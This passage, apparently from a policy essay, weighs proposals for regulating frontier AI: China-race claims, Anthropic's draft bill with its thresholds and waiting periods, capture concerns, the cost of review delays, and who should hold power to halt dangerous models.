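None of these checks tests the claim that American officials use most often, that slowing down would let China win. Mozilla puts the gap between the two countries at about four months, and Amodei puts it at 6 to 12. Hot Air cites an index on which a model published on November 4 by the Chinese company Moonshot trails OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by only 0.6 points. All three sources have a position to defend. Amodei wants to show that America can slow down without losing to China, Mozilla promotes open models, and Hot Air thinks pacing is hopeless.

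Evidence about intent is just as easy to cherry-pick. Hot Air mentions a road map toward recursive self-improvement that 33 researchers from ByteDance and Chinese research institutions posted in September. It also mentions that China's AI safety framework warns about recursive self-improvement.

The federal testing center could do this job, and did part of it in 2025 when it evaluated the Chinese company DeepSeek's models. But the center belongs to the Commerce Department, in an administration that has promised to win the race. A better assessor would be less tied to that promise and would publish its methods. It would estimate how far behind China is, whether Chinese developers are copying or inventing, and how much a given rule would shrink the lead. The CIA had no such assessor in 1953, and ten years later Helms could still defend the drug tests by citing what an enemy might be able to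 do.

A common rule answers the argument that "someone else will do it", but only among the people it binds. State and European laws cover foreign companies that do business in those places. Amodei's waiting period would in practice bind American developers, as Hot Air complains. He would pair it with tighter export controls on chips and limits on China's remote use of foreign data centers, so that Chinese developers can't easily take the lead while Americans wait.

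Others in Congress would go further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. The ban would end the American companies' dilemma about racing one another, but it would not resolve the question about China.

### Capture and cost

David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture depends partly on who has to comply. VandeHei and Allen quote him as saying the plan "does not work at all for the long tail of small custom models". The policy framework behind Anthropic's bill would exempt small startups. It would cover only developers that train very large models and also have either yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

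A critic quoted by Hot Air says the sample bill defined a frontier model as one trained with 10²⁵ computing operations, while today's leading models take about 10²⁷ and California and New York set the threshold at 10²⁶. A threshold at 1% of the computation used for leading models would cover many companies that are far from the frontier. The revenue and spending test would exempt most of them, so a small developer should check that the final text includes it.

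Hot Air's second charge is that the evaluators are Anthropic's friends, and that the company's founders and outside auditors come from one small movement with shared funders and personal ties. The article relies heavily on insinuation and identifies no evaluation that came out wrong, and METR has just said publicly that Anthropic's report understated the problem. The worry about close ties in a small profession is still legitimate. The committees of 1966 were also made up of colleagues, and they approved a good deal of questionable research. Requiring evaluators to disclose their ties and letting a government assign them would help more than excluding everyone with a personal connection to Anthropic, which might leave nobody qualified.

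### Delay

People who have dealt with IRBs often dread the idea of one for AI. In late 2007 the federal office that oversees IRBs ruled that a project in Michigan intensive care units needed fuller ethics review. The researchers had been getting doctors to follow a short hygiene checklist, and bloodstream infections from catheters had fallen by about two-thirds. They had to stop collecting data until the office relented early in 2008. Reviewers have a standing reason to be slow, because an official who approves a harmful study may lose his job but is unlikely to hear from the families of patients who died because a good study started late.

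A fixed waiting period avoids part of this problem, because it ends on a known date whether or not the reviewer is ready. It also costs less than its length suggests. Suppose a new model lets researchers work *s* times as fast as the old one, and the law makes them wait *w* days before using it. They keep working at the old speed while they wait, so they lose

*w* × (1 − 1/*s*) days

If the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, a 75-day wait delays the next advance by 25 days. If it makes research five times as fast, the same wait delays the next advance by 60 days. The rule slows development most when AI is doing most of the work, which is when Amodei is most worried. By the same formula, Anthropic's 14-day wait causes a delay of less than five days if the speedup is 1.5 times.

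Blocking a model until an agency is satisfied is more dangerous in this respect, because the delay has no fixed end. The opposite mistake, which the Institute for Security and Technology criticizes, is a deadline after which the developer can go ahead even if nobody has examined the model. A middle course would let the developer go ahead at the deadline only if the agency had received everything it asked for. A slow agency then couldn't hold up a model past the deadline, and a developer couldn't gain by withholding documents.

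### Who could abuse the power to stop

A government with the power to halt dangerous models could also use it against a company that has annoyed the president. According to CNA, the Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February, and in June Washington forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Wiblin criticizes the draft bill but says he understands why Anthropic wouldn't want to give such an administration broad discretion. He expects hostile officials would use that discretion to extract political concessions while ignoring research that was actually dangerous.

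Anthropic's draft dealt with this by making the power hard to use. That protects the company from a vindictive official, but it doesn't protect the public when officials fail to act. If only the Commerce Department can go to court, and its leaders believe that nothing matters except beating China, no request will reach the judge.

Wiblin proposes letting state attorneys general petition the same court. Politicians would still need a judge's approval to act against a company, but one uninterested cabinet member could no longer prevent the case from being heard. He would also let states keep their own powers for now, partly because he thinks it is dangerous for the officials who control the army and the intelligence agencies to control AI companies as well.

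thezvi wants the model taken offline first and the argument afterwards. He points out that the government already behaves this way, as the June suspension showed, but without a settled procedure. Under a written one, an emergency order could take effect at once and lapse within days unless a judge upheld it, and officials would have to put their evidence in front of her. A company that had really annoyed the president would be better off with that than with what happened to Anthropic in June.
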